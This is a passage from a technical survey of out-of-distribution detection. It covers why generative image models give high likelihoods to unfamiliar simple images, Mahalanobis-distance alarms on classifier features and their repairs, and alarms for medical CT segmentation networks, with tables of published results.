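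Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem express the same idea mathematically by splitting the average log-likelihood into divergence and entropy. The 2018 figures allow a rough check. SVHN images take 2.057 bits under a Glow trained on SVHN and 2.389 under the one trained on CIFAR-10, so using the wrong model adds about 0.33 bits. But each dataset's bits under its own model, a rough stand-in for its entropy, are 1.41 lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. Subtracting the added 0.33 bits from this difference leaves SVHN about 1.08 bits below CIFAR-10 under the CIFAR-10 model.

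Entropy alone doesn't explain why networks assign higher likelihood to simple images that are rare or absent in their training data. Lu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood, then retrained the models on the 10% of training images with the lowest likelihood, and then on just one of those images. The table shows how closely each new ranking matched that of the fully trained model, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two stages of training.

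| Training data | iGPT (autoregressive) | PixelCNN++ (autoregressive) | Glow (flow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Least likely 10% | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| One image | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.89, 0.84 |

Even after training only on complex images, the models ranked simple ones highest. Glow had some of this preference before training, which is evidence that its architecture contributes. The other two acquired it in training, though PixelCNN++ did not when trained on a single image. A perfect model of one image would give every other image zero probability, so the ranking must come from the way these networks generalise. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that model error plays a part, but it doesn't show how much of the SVHN result is due to error.

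The preference also appears with data other than photographs. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a model of brain recordings gave its highest likelihoods to completely flat segments. It also consistently gave higher likelihoods to recordings with an altered sampling rate than to ID ones. Results for molecules were better. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), most OOD sets of proteins with bound molecules had lower likelihoods than the training data, and the paper attributes the one exception to simplicity.

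### Changing the prior

The prior is the simple distribution that a model's *z* or code should follow, usually a single Gaussian. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argued that using a single Gaussian contributes to the problem. If the data form separate clusters, a smooth invertible map from a single Gaussian has to leave some density between them.

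They demonstrated this with a small flow trained on two clusters in a plane. Points midway between the clusters had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the data's −3.25. With a prior of two Gaussians, one for each cluster, the average for the midway points fell to −40.11.

Kamoi and Kobayashi trained models on two FashionMNIST classes, trousers and sneakers, and gave each class its own Gaussian in the prior. With Glow, this lowered the average log-likelihood of MNIST digits from −1,372 under a single Gaussian to −2,680, below that of the clothing. But a Glow with a single Gaussian, trained only on sneakers, still gave the digits −1,595, so the mismatch between one Gaussian and two classes can't be the whole cause of their high likelihood. Kamoi and Kobayashi infer that separating the classes in *z* moves images unlike the training data away from the dense regions.

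The method worked less well on photographs. Even one CIFAR-10 class was too varied, so they split two classes into clusters and trained on one cluster from each. The mixture prior lowered the likelihood of SVHN images but had only a limited effect with Glow. They concluded that the method is hard to apply to complex data.

### Testing typicality, one image or many

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues applied the two-sided typicality test to batches of images, comparing each batch's average log-likelihood with the average for the training data. They set the threshold on held-out ID images to give a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The table shows the share of OOD batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces.

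| Model and training data | OOD data | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches help because the average of *M* independent log-likelihoods has a spread √*M* times smaller than that of a single one, while the difference between the two datasets' means stays the same. If the means are equal, increasing the batch size doesn't help. The means are nearly equal for PixelCNN on NotMNIST and for a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 flagged only about 20% of 150-image batches from CIFAR-100 as OOD.

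A batch test could therefore reveal that a new scanner has changed a hospital's images, but it can't show which scan in a mixed batch is unusual. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tested single images with newer flow models. It compared likelihood and typicality with Serrà and colleagues' correction, which subtracts an image's compressed file size from its negative log-likelihood under the model, both in bits per dimension. The paper's own method uses the flow to turn an image into *z* and checks whether the numbers in *z* look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The figures are AUROCs.

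| ID data | OOD data | Low likelihood | Typicality | Compression correction | Test on *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

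Typicality and the compression correction both fixed the best-known failure, but each did worse than chance on at least one other pair. The test on *z* was the best or nearly the best on every pair, though its score of 0.671 on CelebA would make it a poor detector there. These results show that a flow can contain information about unfamiliar images that its likelihood doesn't reflect.

Resizing images can also distort such comparisons. Bomatter and colleagues shrank CelebA images to the size of CIFAR-10 images, because enlarging the CIFAR-10 images would have blurred them and made the datasets easy to tell apart. They cite another detector whose AUROC on this pair was 0.999 with enlarged images and 0.502 with shrunken ones.

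### Likelihood ratios against a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a second generative model on randomly altered ID data. This background model should learn general statistics but lose the patterns that distinguish the ID classes. The score is

$$\log p_{\text{model}}(x)-\log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

If every input consists of a background part and a meaningful part that are independent, each likelihood is a product of two factors, one for each part. If both models describe the background equally well, the background factor cancels in the likelihood ratio.

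In DNA sequences, one background statistic is the share of the letters G and C. The likelihood ratio was roughly independent of this share and raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar organisms to 0.755. It still misordered about one in four pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution sequences. Ren and colleagues also report a significant improvement for image models.

A NeurIPS reviewer questioned whether background and meaning are independent, giving the example of darkening an image, which can affect the pixels that show the object as well as those around it. In medical images, a new scanner may change the same contrast and noise that a background model is meant to cancel, so a ratio that works well for new classes could miss a change of scanner.

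### Does the failure belong to pixel space?

Järve and colleagues tested whether likelihood works better on features by training a diffusion model on the 512 penultimate-layer features of a ResNet-18 classifier. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data step by step, and its likelihood can be computed from those steps. The test data came from OpenOOD, a benchmark that specifies which datasets count as near-OOD and far-OOD. Each table cell gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC.

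| Reference data | Diffusion likelihood | One diagonal Gaussian | Distance to nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873, 0.917 | 0.692, 0.754 | 0.906, 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762, 0.794 | 0.705, 0.672 | 0.802, 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522, 0.638 | 0.709, 0.772 | 0.816, 0.932 |

With CIFAR-10 as reference data, the diffusion likelihood had an AUROC of 0.933 on SVHN, compared with 0.105 for Bomatter and colleagues' likelihood in pixel space, so the reversal is not inevitable. Järve and colleagues conclude that feature space is suitable for density-based detection, but their results on ImageNet-200, a 200-class dataset, only weakly support this. There the diffusion likelihood was close to chance on near-OOD data and did worse than a single diagonal Gaussian. They suggest that the diffusion model had too little capacity or training. Giving it the class labels didn't help, and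 lowered the near-OOD AUROC to 0.500.

The study also can't show that pixels caused the earlier failures, because it didn't train a comparable diffusion model on pixels. The features came from a classifier trained with labels, so the improvement may be due to what the network learned from the labels, to the smaller number of dimensions, or both. A stronger test would use the same density model to compare these features with features of the same dimension learned without labels.

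### What carries over to a Gaussian fitted to features

The image experiments show that a model can fit its reference data well and still assign higher likelihoods to inputs from outside that distribution. A high likelihood on held-out ID data is therefore not evidence that a density alarm works, and developers have to test detection directly. Blank, blurred or heavily smoothed scans are useful test cases because image models tend to assign high likelihoods to simple inputs.

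The SVHN result does not carry over to classifier features, where Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance usually ranked the same house numbers as more unusual than the CIFAR-10 photographs. A Gaussian fitted to features doesn't predict pixels from their neighbours, so a smooth image gains no direct advantage. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that the reversal is rare in tables of data, which, like feature vectors, have no neighbouring pixels.

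A related failure could still occur if the network maps a blank scan to features close to a class mean, and likelihoods of whole images can't be used to detect this. These experiments also measured only whether a score separated datasets, so they don't show whether a classifier would have been wrong on the low-likelihood images.

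## Experiments with densities of a classifier's features

Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis alarm on networks that sort small photographs into ten or a hundred classes. On larger networks, its results vary widely. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) applied the alarm to 44 public networks that sort photographs into ImageNet's thousand classes. Two of them, both transformers, were SwinV2-B, which classified 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, and a ViT-B trained with a recipe called augreg, which classified 84.5% correctly. The OOD images came from NINCO, a dataset whose makers removed all images of ImageNet's classes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, the alarm missed 58.2% of NINCO images on SwinV2-B and 31.3% on the ViT-B, so the more accurate network had almost twice the miss rate.

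### Testing the Gaussian assumptions

Müller and Hein tested the alarm's two assumptions, Gaussian classes and a shared covariance. For the first, they used the length of the feature vector, ‖*z*‖. In many dimensions, a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ mostly produces vectors with

$$\lVert z\rVert^2\approx\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$$

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. For example, if a class has 1,000 independent features with variance 1 and a mean of length 32, nearly all its vectors have lengths between 43 and 47.

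Müller and Hein drew random vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features and compared their lengths with those of the training features. The features' lengths varied much more, both within classes and between them. Along single directions, the features also took extreme values more often than they would under a Gaussian. The features of the augreg ViT-B were close to Gaussian on both checks.

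To test the second assumption, they compared each class's own covariance Σ_c with the shared one:

$$\mathbb E_u\big[(u^\top A_c\,u)^2\big],\qquad A_c=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c-\Sigma)\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

Here *u* is a random unit vector. The expression is the average squared relative difference between the class's variance and the shared variance, after the features are rescaled so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction. Its average over classes was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg ViT-B. The square roots of these values are about 0.51 and 0.22, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about half in SwinV2-B and about a fifth in the ViT-B.

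### How short feature vectors escape detection

In SwinV2-B, longer feature vectors tended to get larger Mahalanobis distances, whether the image was ID or OOD. To confirm that length was responsible, Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vectors of the NINCO images by a constant and left the ImageNet vectors unchanged. The alarm flagged every NINCO image when they doubled the lengths and none when they halved them. It also accepted vectors of length zero, which are the same for every image.

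A small example shows how a shared covariance can cause this. Suppose two equally common classes, A and B, have means (4, 0) and (0, 28), and standard deviations of 1 and 7 in each feature. The shared variance is (1 + 49)/2 = 25. An input at (−1, −1) is about five of A's standard deviations from A's mean, but its Mahalanobis distance to A is only about 1, so the alarm accepts it. B's large variance raises the shared variance, so the alarm accepts inputs too far from A, which lies close to the origin.

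Separate covariances would solve the problem in this example. On ImageNet, developers would have to estimate a thousand covariance matrices for SwinV2-B's 1,024 features, each from about 1,300 images. Müller and Hein report that attempts to use such mixtures at ImageNet scale without changing how the network is trained have so far failed.

Short vectors also explain why the alarm can miss very simple images. A plain black image has little variation, so it often produces small activations and a short feature vector. Müller and Hein tested the alarm on 17 sets of synthetic images, such as noise and single colours, and counted a test as failed if the alarm missed at least 10% of the set. The alarm failed 10 tests with SwinV2 and 14 with a ViT pretrained by CLIP, which trains a model to match images with captions.

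### Length normalisation and relative distance

Müller and Hein's repair is to divide every feature vector by its length:

$$\hat z=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

Dividing each feature vector by its length, both before estimating the means and the covariance and for each new input, keeps only the vector's direction. In the example, each class's standard deviation is a quarter of the length of its mean, so both classes have about the same spread after normalisation. The input at (−1, −1) then has a Mahalanobis distance of about 100 and clearly raises the alarm. In SwinV2-B, normalisation reduced the measure of covariance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12 and brought the features closer to a Gaussian.

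Another common repair, the relative Mahalanobis distance, leaves the features alone and changes the score. Ren, Fort and colleagues proposed it in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). Its background Gaussian, fitted to all classes together, has mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀:

$$D_{\text{rel}}(z)=\min_c D_c(z)-D_0(z),\qquad D_0(z)=(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

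Up to a constant, this is −2 times the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

The subtraction cancels variation that is the same in every class. In the earlier example with classes at (0, 0) and (6, 0), the background Gaussian has mean (3, 0) and variances 13 and 0.25. The ordinary point (0, 0) has a relative distance of 0 − 0.69 = −0.69. The point (0, 2), which the plain distance flagged, has a relative distance of 16 − 16.69, which is also −0.69. The ambiguous midpoint (3, 0) has the highest relative distance of the three, 2.25. Relative distance ignores deviations in features that don't help tell the classes apart. This is useful if those features only add noise, but it can hide a shift that appears mainly in them, as one caused by a change of scanner might.

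The table gives miss rates at 95% acceptance on NINCO. "Augreg2" is a ViT-B that started from the same pretrained weights as the augreg model but used different settings in its final training.

| Network | Accuracy | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Relative | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 48.2% | 58.2% | 48.2% | 31.3% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 84.5% | 56.8% | 31.3% | 35.2% | 35.7% |
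| ViT-B, augreg2 | 85.1% | 62.1% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 45.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 88.2% | 38.7% | 34.6% | 27.7% | 18.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 76.0% | 69.9% | 58.2% | 61.0% |
| Average of 44 | 84.4% | 58.9% | 53.8% | 49.2% | 42.9% |

Over five OOD datasets, including NINCO, normalisation lowered the average miss rate of the 44 networks from 42.5% to 34.9%. It helped all but a ResNet-50 and two augreg ViTs, whose features already fitted the assumptions well. Normalisation also eliminated the failures on simple synthetic images in all three networks for which Müller and Hein highlight this test. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the average miss rate fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

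The two augreg models show how much the result depends on training. They have the same architecture and started from the same weights, and augreg2 is slightly more accurate, yet its plain Mahalanobis alarm missed more than twice as many NINCO images. A developer who fine-tunes a network again therefore needs to retest the alarm, even if accuracy has hardly changed.

Relative distance helped mainly with near-OOD images. For a ResNet-101, it lowered the average miss rate on the two near-OOD datasets from 73.1% to 62.8%, but raised it on the three far-OOD datasets from 27.7% to 50.8%. This fits the example, in which relative distance discards unusual values of features that don't separate the classes.

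Even after normalisation, the alarm missed 43% of NINCO images on average. Some of that error may come from the Gaussian model and some from the features.

### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues tried to separate these sources of error in four ImageNet networks, two ResNets and two ViTs. Their OOD data included ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's thousand. For each network and OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features, then tested it on new ones. They attributed the classifier's remaining error to indistinguishable features, and describe this error as irreducible for any method that uses those features.

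A linear classifier can miss differences that a distance would detect. Suppose ID and OOD features have the same mean but the OOD features are spread much more widely. No linear score separates them better than chance, but in many dimensions their distances from the mean would separate them easily. The measured error is therefore a limit for linear scores, and only an estimate of the limit for other methods.

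A smaller experiment shows more directly how features can lack the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. This feature collapse occurred because the network had only needed to tell cats from vehicles. The classifier necessarily misclassifies every dog, but the Mahalanobis distance would not flag most of them.

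The second source of error is irrelevant features, which differ little between the ID and OOD data but still add to the distance. To measure their effect, Li and colleagues computed principal components from the ID and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. In the ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier.

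A developer can't use this procedure as it stands, because it requires examples of the shift. The choice of components also didn't carry over from one shift to another. In one of the ViTs, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it worse on pictures of textures and on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs.

Larger networks had less of both kinds of error, but even the largest, a ViT-G pretrained with DINOv2 on a huge collection of images, still had some. With this network, the linear classifier's AUROC for ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, and choosing the components with knowledge of the OOD data still gave better results than the best practical method.

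### A worse fit that detected better

Irrelevant features may also explain a result that seems to count against using densities at all. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to the features of a ResNet-50, with a shared covariance Σ. They then gradually replaced that covariance with the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha I,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

As α rose, the likelihood of ID test images fell, so the model fit the ID data less well. But the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. With the identity matrix, the score is the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean.

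A poor estimate of Σ is unlikely to be the main cause here, even though the formula resembles the shrinkage that Talur and colleagues used to repair a covariance estimated from 60 examples. ImageNet has more than a million training images, and if Σ had contained serious estimation errors, a little shrinkage should also have raised the likelihood of new ID images, but the likelihood fell.

A wrong model is a more plausible cause. The fitted Gaussians describe the ID data better than any other Gaussians with a shared covariance, but they may still describe it poorly, so the experiment leaves open how well the exact density of the features would work. It does show that developers can't rely on the likelihood of ID data to choose the covariance for an alarm. Some changes even lower the likelihood without affecting detection. For example, doubling every variance in a well-fitted model makes the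 ID data less likely but scales all Mahalanobis distances by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

The scaling of the features may also contribute. Moving towards the identity matrix reduces the weight of directions with little variance and changes how a vector's length affects its score. In Müller and Hein's tests of another ResNet-50, length normalisation lowered the average near-OOD miss rate from 75.5% to 65.4%, so unequal lengths can harm near-OOD detection in this architecture. Repeating Li and colleagues' experiment on normalised features would show how much of their result depends on length.

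Müller and Hein normalised the features, while Li and colleagues kept the features and changed the covariance. Their results on whether a better Gaussian fit helps therefore do not necessarily conflict, though they seem to at first. Because normalisation changes the coordinates, likelihoods before and after the change are comparable only in the study by Li and colleagues.

The result probably also depends on the shift. Kamoi and Kobayashi's house numbers stood out mainly in the small-variance directions, and the identity matrix removes the large weights on those directions. ImageNet-OOD contains new classes of ordinary photographs, which may differ from the known classes mainly in the directions where the known classes differ from one another. For such a shift, large weights on the small-variance directions would amplify noise. The house-number result does not hold generally, since in *A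 Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), discarding small-variance directions improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks.

### Taking features from another network

A developer can avoid some of these problems by fitting the density to features from a different network that has learned to represent far more than the monitored classifier needs. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, did this for street scenes with four large pretrained networks: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO. Their reference data were the Cityscapes images used to train the driving system's own network.

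They aimed to model the whole distribution of the features without class labels. One model was a Gaussian mixture. They chose its number of components with the Akaike criterion, which rewards a good fit but penalises extra parameters. Another was a normalising flow, the kind of invertible network used earlier to model whole images. They also tried simpler scores, such as the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average training features.

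The tests covered both semantic shift (new objects) and covariate shift (changed conditions). The OOD images with new objects included Lost and Found, which shows hazards on the road under conditions that match Cityscapes. The changed conditions included fog, rain, snow, night and lens flare. Densities fitted to the pretrained features detected OOD images better than existing methods. They also identified images on which a separate segmentation network was more likely to make errors, which is direct evidence that the density indicated risk and not just which dataset an image came from.

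This is favourable evidence for density alarms, but it doesn't show that a classifier's own features are good enough for one. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks might give dogs and cats similar features, while a density fitted to DINOv2 features could detect the dogs. But an alarm based on a separate network may respond to changes that don't affect the classifier's predictions. A developer using such an alarm needs to check its scores against the classifier's errors, as Keser and colleagues did.

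A classifier's own features can also work well for an alarm if its pretraining suits the method. In Müller and Hein's comparison, a large ViT trained with augreg had an average miss rate of 21.0% on the five datasets with the plain Mahalanobis distance. A large EVA02 network with normalised features had the lowest miss rate, 17.7%, and was also the most accurate of the 44 networks, at 90.1%.

### Predicting performance from ID data

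A developer without examples of the coming shift needs to judge from ID data whether a network's features suit a Mahalanobis alarm. The experiments in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* link the alarm's miss rate to two properties of ID features. The first is local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. If *r_j* is the distance from a feature vector to its *j*-th nearest neighbour, the estimate for that vector is

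$$m=-\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

with *k* = 50, and the study averages this over the dataset. If the data lie along a curve, *m* is close to 1, and if they fill a surface, it is close to 2.

The second property is how quickly the variance within classes falls from the largest principal component to the smallest, measured by the slope *s* of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances. Networks with a smaller product *m*|*s*| tended to have lower miss rates.

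The study then uses the same product to choose how strongly to normalise each network's features:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}$$

Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 scales every vector to length 1. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. To choose β without OOD data, the study computes *m*|*s*| for values of β from −2 to 2 and usually picks the β at the curve's peak or trough.

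The table gives average miss rates over the five OOD datasets. The first row averages 12 networks.

| Networks | No normalisation | Length 1 | β chosen from ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet-12k, then ImageNet | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| EVA02, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 40.8% | 38.2% | 39.5% |

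The rule correctly left the ViT's features almost unchanged and normalised those of the CLIP network, but its choice for EVA02 was worse than setting every length to 1. On average, it gained only 0.7 percentage points over that simple setting. The product also calls for caution because a smaller value is better when comparing networks, yet within one network the rule usually picks the β with the largest value. According to the study, the comparison between networks need not determine the best setting within one. The product is therefore useful for choosing a setting, but a low value does not guarantee that an alarm will work.

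Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier asked more broadly which of 22 scores would suit a given network. They used several methods to train classifiers on CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 with different numbers of classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, and grouped the OOD datasets into near, middle and far. Scores based on the class probabilities were best at finding misclassified ID images in both convolutional networks and ViTs. The best scores for finding OOD images depended on the network and how far the data had shifted.

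On these smaller datasets, the length-normalised Mahalanobis distance beat the plain one in 93% of comparisons on a convolutional network, VGG-13, and in 61% on ViTs, but it still rarely ranked among the best scores. On ImageNet it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the plain distance was best in 6%. The advantage Müller and Hein found on ImageNet therefore doesn't extend to every classifier.

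To predict which scores would do well, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier computed eight measures of neural collapse from the training data. Neural collapse is the tendency, late in training, for the features of each class to shrink towards their mean while the class means spread out evenly. They fitted a simple statistical model on VGG-13 networks that uses these measures to shortlist scores, then tested it on ResNet-18 networks.

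They judged each shortlist by its regret, the gap in performance between its best score and the best of all 22. Compared with always using the strongest single score, the shortlists reduced regret by 55% on near shifts and 80% on far ones. That comparison favors the shortlists, since each had about eight scores and was judged only by its best one, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, they reduced regret by about 36% on near shifts and 65% on far ones.

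The predictions didn't hold for less similar networks. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned ViTs, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones, and for networks pretrained without labels, the method failed on far shifts. Even a correct shortlist only ranks the available scores, and the best score may still miss most OOD inputs, so developers still need to test an alarm on examples of the shifts they expect. Measurements of ID data may also be less reliable in medicine, where the reference set may contain a few dozen patients instead of ImageNet's million images.

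## Medical segmentation: detecting known shifts

Researchers can test an alarm on a segmentation network with scans whose shift they already know, such as scans from another hospital or copies with added noise. Hong and colleagues list seven things that can differ between medical images: the imaging method, the body region, the viewing angle, the image quality, the acquisition protocol, the class of the target and the group of patients. The main tests of this kind date from 2020 to 2023, so their figures describe older networks and alarms. Detection was nearly perfect in several of them, but in the broadest test, existing alarms missed many shifted scans.

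### One Gaussian for all the patches of a scan

In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) built an alarm for a network that outlines Covid-19 lesions in chest CT scans. The network was an nnU-Net, a version of the U-Net that adapts its architecture and settings to the training data. They trained it on 160 scans from various centres and countries, taken from a public challenge, and kept 39 more as in-distribution (ID) test scans.

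A CT scan is too large for the network to process at once, so nnU-Net cuts it into overlapping patches of 256 × 256 × 28 voxels. The alarm follows the same scheme:

1. Run the training patches through the network and take the activations at the end of the encoder.
2. Average neighbouring positions in blocks of 2 × 2 × 2, and repeat until each patch has fewer than 10,000 numbers.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the feature vectors of all training patches, regardless of class.
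4. For a new scan, compute the Mahalanobis distance of each patch and give that value to every voxel in the patch. Where patches overlap, combine their values with more weight on voxels near a patch's centre, as nnU-Net does with its predictions.
5. Average over all voxels to get one score for the scan.

The averaging in step 2 keeps the computation manageable. Estimating a covariance for 10,000 numbers took at most 82 seconds, while estimating one for 20,000 took almost two hours. The alarm needs no retraining and only one pass through the network. A later adaptation to tissue images, *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), instead uses a Gaussian for each class and measures the distance only to the predicted class.

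González and colleagues tested the lung alarm on several kinds of shift. Mosmed and Radiopedia are public sets of chest CT scans. The in-house scans came from one hospital cohort, half from patients with Covid-19 and half mostly from patients with similar-looking diseases. The artefacts and geometric changes were artificial alterations of the 39 ID test scans. The spleen and colon scans represent images sent to the wrong network. The last column gives the best of six methods based on the network's outputs, such as softmax confidence, dropout, and test-time augmentation, which compares predictions for flipped copies of a scan.

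| OOD scans | AUROC | Share missed | Best other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosmed and Radiopedia | 0.96 | 4% | 0.75 |
| In-house, Covid-19 | 0.93 | 14% | 0.89 |
| In-house, other patients | 0.92 | 18% | 0.95 |
| Artefacts (noise, blur, ghosting, spikes) | 0.83 | 45% | 0.63 |
| Geometric changes (scaling, rotation, translation) | 0.89 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Spleen CT | 0.96 | 7% | 0.95 |
| Colon CT | 0.98 | 0% | 0.95 |

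The alarm had its largest advantage on other datasets of lung scans. On spleen and colon scans, test-time augmentation had nearly the same AUROC as the alarm. Artefacts were the hardest shift to detect, perhaps because the training scans already contained similar patterns.

The in-house results suggest that the alarm responded more to the hospital than to the disease. The training data contained only patients with Covid-19, yet the alarm flagged in-house scans of Covid-19 patients about as often as in-house scans of other patients. The network segmented the other patients' scans much worse, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

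González and colleagues also trained networks to segment the hippocampus and the prostate in MRI. The alarm detected every scan from other datasets, with an AUROC of 1.0 for both organs. But these shifts were easy to detect. Softmax confidence also reached 1.0 on the hippocampus, and dropout did on the prostate.

### The choice of layer and threshold

The alarm's performance depended strongly on which layer supplied the features. Features from the end of the encoder, in the middle of the network, gave an AUROC of 0.96 for other datasets and 0.86 for all artificial changes together. The first decoder block did about as well. The first encoder block gave 0.81 and 0.21, and the second value means that the altered scans usually looked more ordinary than the originals. The last decoder block gave 0.50 for both.

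The miss rate for that last block was nevertheless 0%, because the alarm flagged every scan, shifted or not. González and colleagues had fitted the Gaussian to the training scans and set the threshold to accept 95% of those same scans. A threshold set this way can reject most new ID scans.

The main alarm had this problem too, but less severely. Its detection error, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, was 0.09 for Mosmed and Radiopedia. With a miss rate of 0.04, this implies that the alarm flagged about 5 of the 39 ID test scans, or 13% instead of the intended 5%. On a second architecture, HighResNet, the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 74% for the layer that González and colleagues judged best.

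An earlier version of the study, *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues, 2021), set the threshold on separate data, but used only four validation scans. A threshold that accepts 95% of four scans must accept all four, so it depends on the highest of their scores. The alarm missed 5% of shifted scans and flagged about 11% of ID test scans. The scans it accepted had a mean Dice score of 0.74, compared with 0.61 for those that dropout accepted.

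The comparison with dropout can depend heavily on the threshold. In the 2021 study, dropout missed 18% of shifted scans while flagging about 17% of ID test scans. In the 2022 study, it missed 79% while flagging only about 3%. The shifted datasets differed slightly, but the looser threshold in 2022 probably explains much of the change. The 2022 study's AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.75 are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on a chosen threshold.

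### Shifted scans that the network segments well

González and colleagues plotted each scan's score against its Dice score, and counted a segmentation as poor if its Dice score was below 0.6. The alarm rejected every poorly segmented scan from Mosmed and Radiopedia. This result matters most for safety because the other methods accepted these silent failures.

The alarm also flagged many shifted scans that the network had segmented well. In one Radiopedia scan, the network detected all the lesions and added only one very small false region, yet the score was above the threshold. Such false warnings take up a radiologist's time, but they don't cause errors to be missed.

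More seriously, the alarm missed ID scans that the network segmented badly because their lesions were small or unlike those in training. It also missed some slightly altered scans with poor segmentations. González and colleagues concluded that OOD detection needs to be combined with a method for finding uncertain predictions on ID data, but neither dropout nor test-time augmentation worked for this in their tests. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) still describes single-network methods based on entropy or test-time augmentation as less reliable under shift than an ensemble.

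Differences in labelling can lower a network's Dice score on another dataset. The experts who labelled the challenge scans marked broad regions around lesions, and the network learned to do the same. The Radiopedia labels follow the lesions more closely, so the network can find every lesion in a Radiopedia scan and still score lower because it marks too much around them.

González and colleagues also measured how closely the alarm's score tracked segmentation quality. They scaled the scores from 0 to 1, grouped the scans by score, and compared each group's mean Dice score with one minus its mean alarm score. The average gap was 0.15 for the Mahalanobis alarm and 0.02 for temperature scaling, which softens the softmax probabilities. But temperature scaling gave most scans nearly the same score, which happened to match their average quality, so a small gap doesn't show that a score separates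 good segmentations from bad ones. Temperature scaling's AUROC for detecting shifted scans was 0.42, worse than chance.

### The likelihood of a compressed scan

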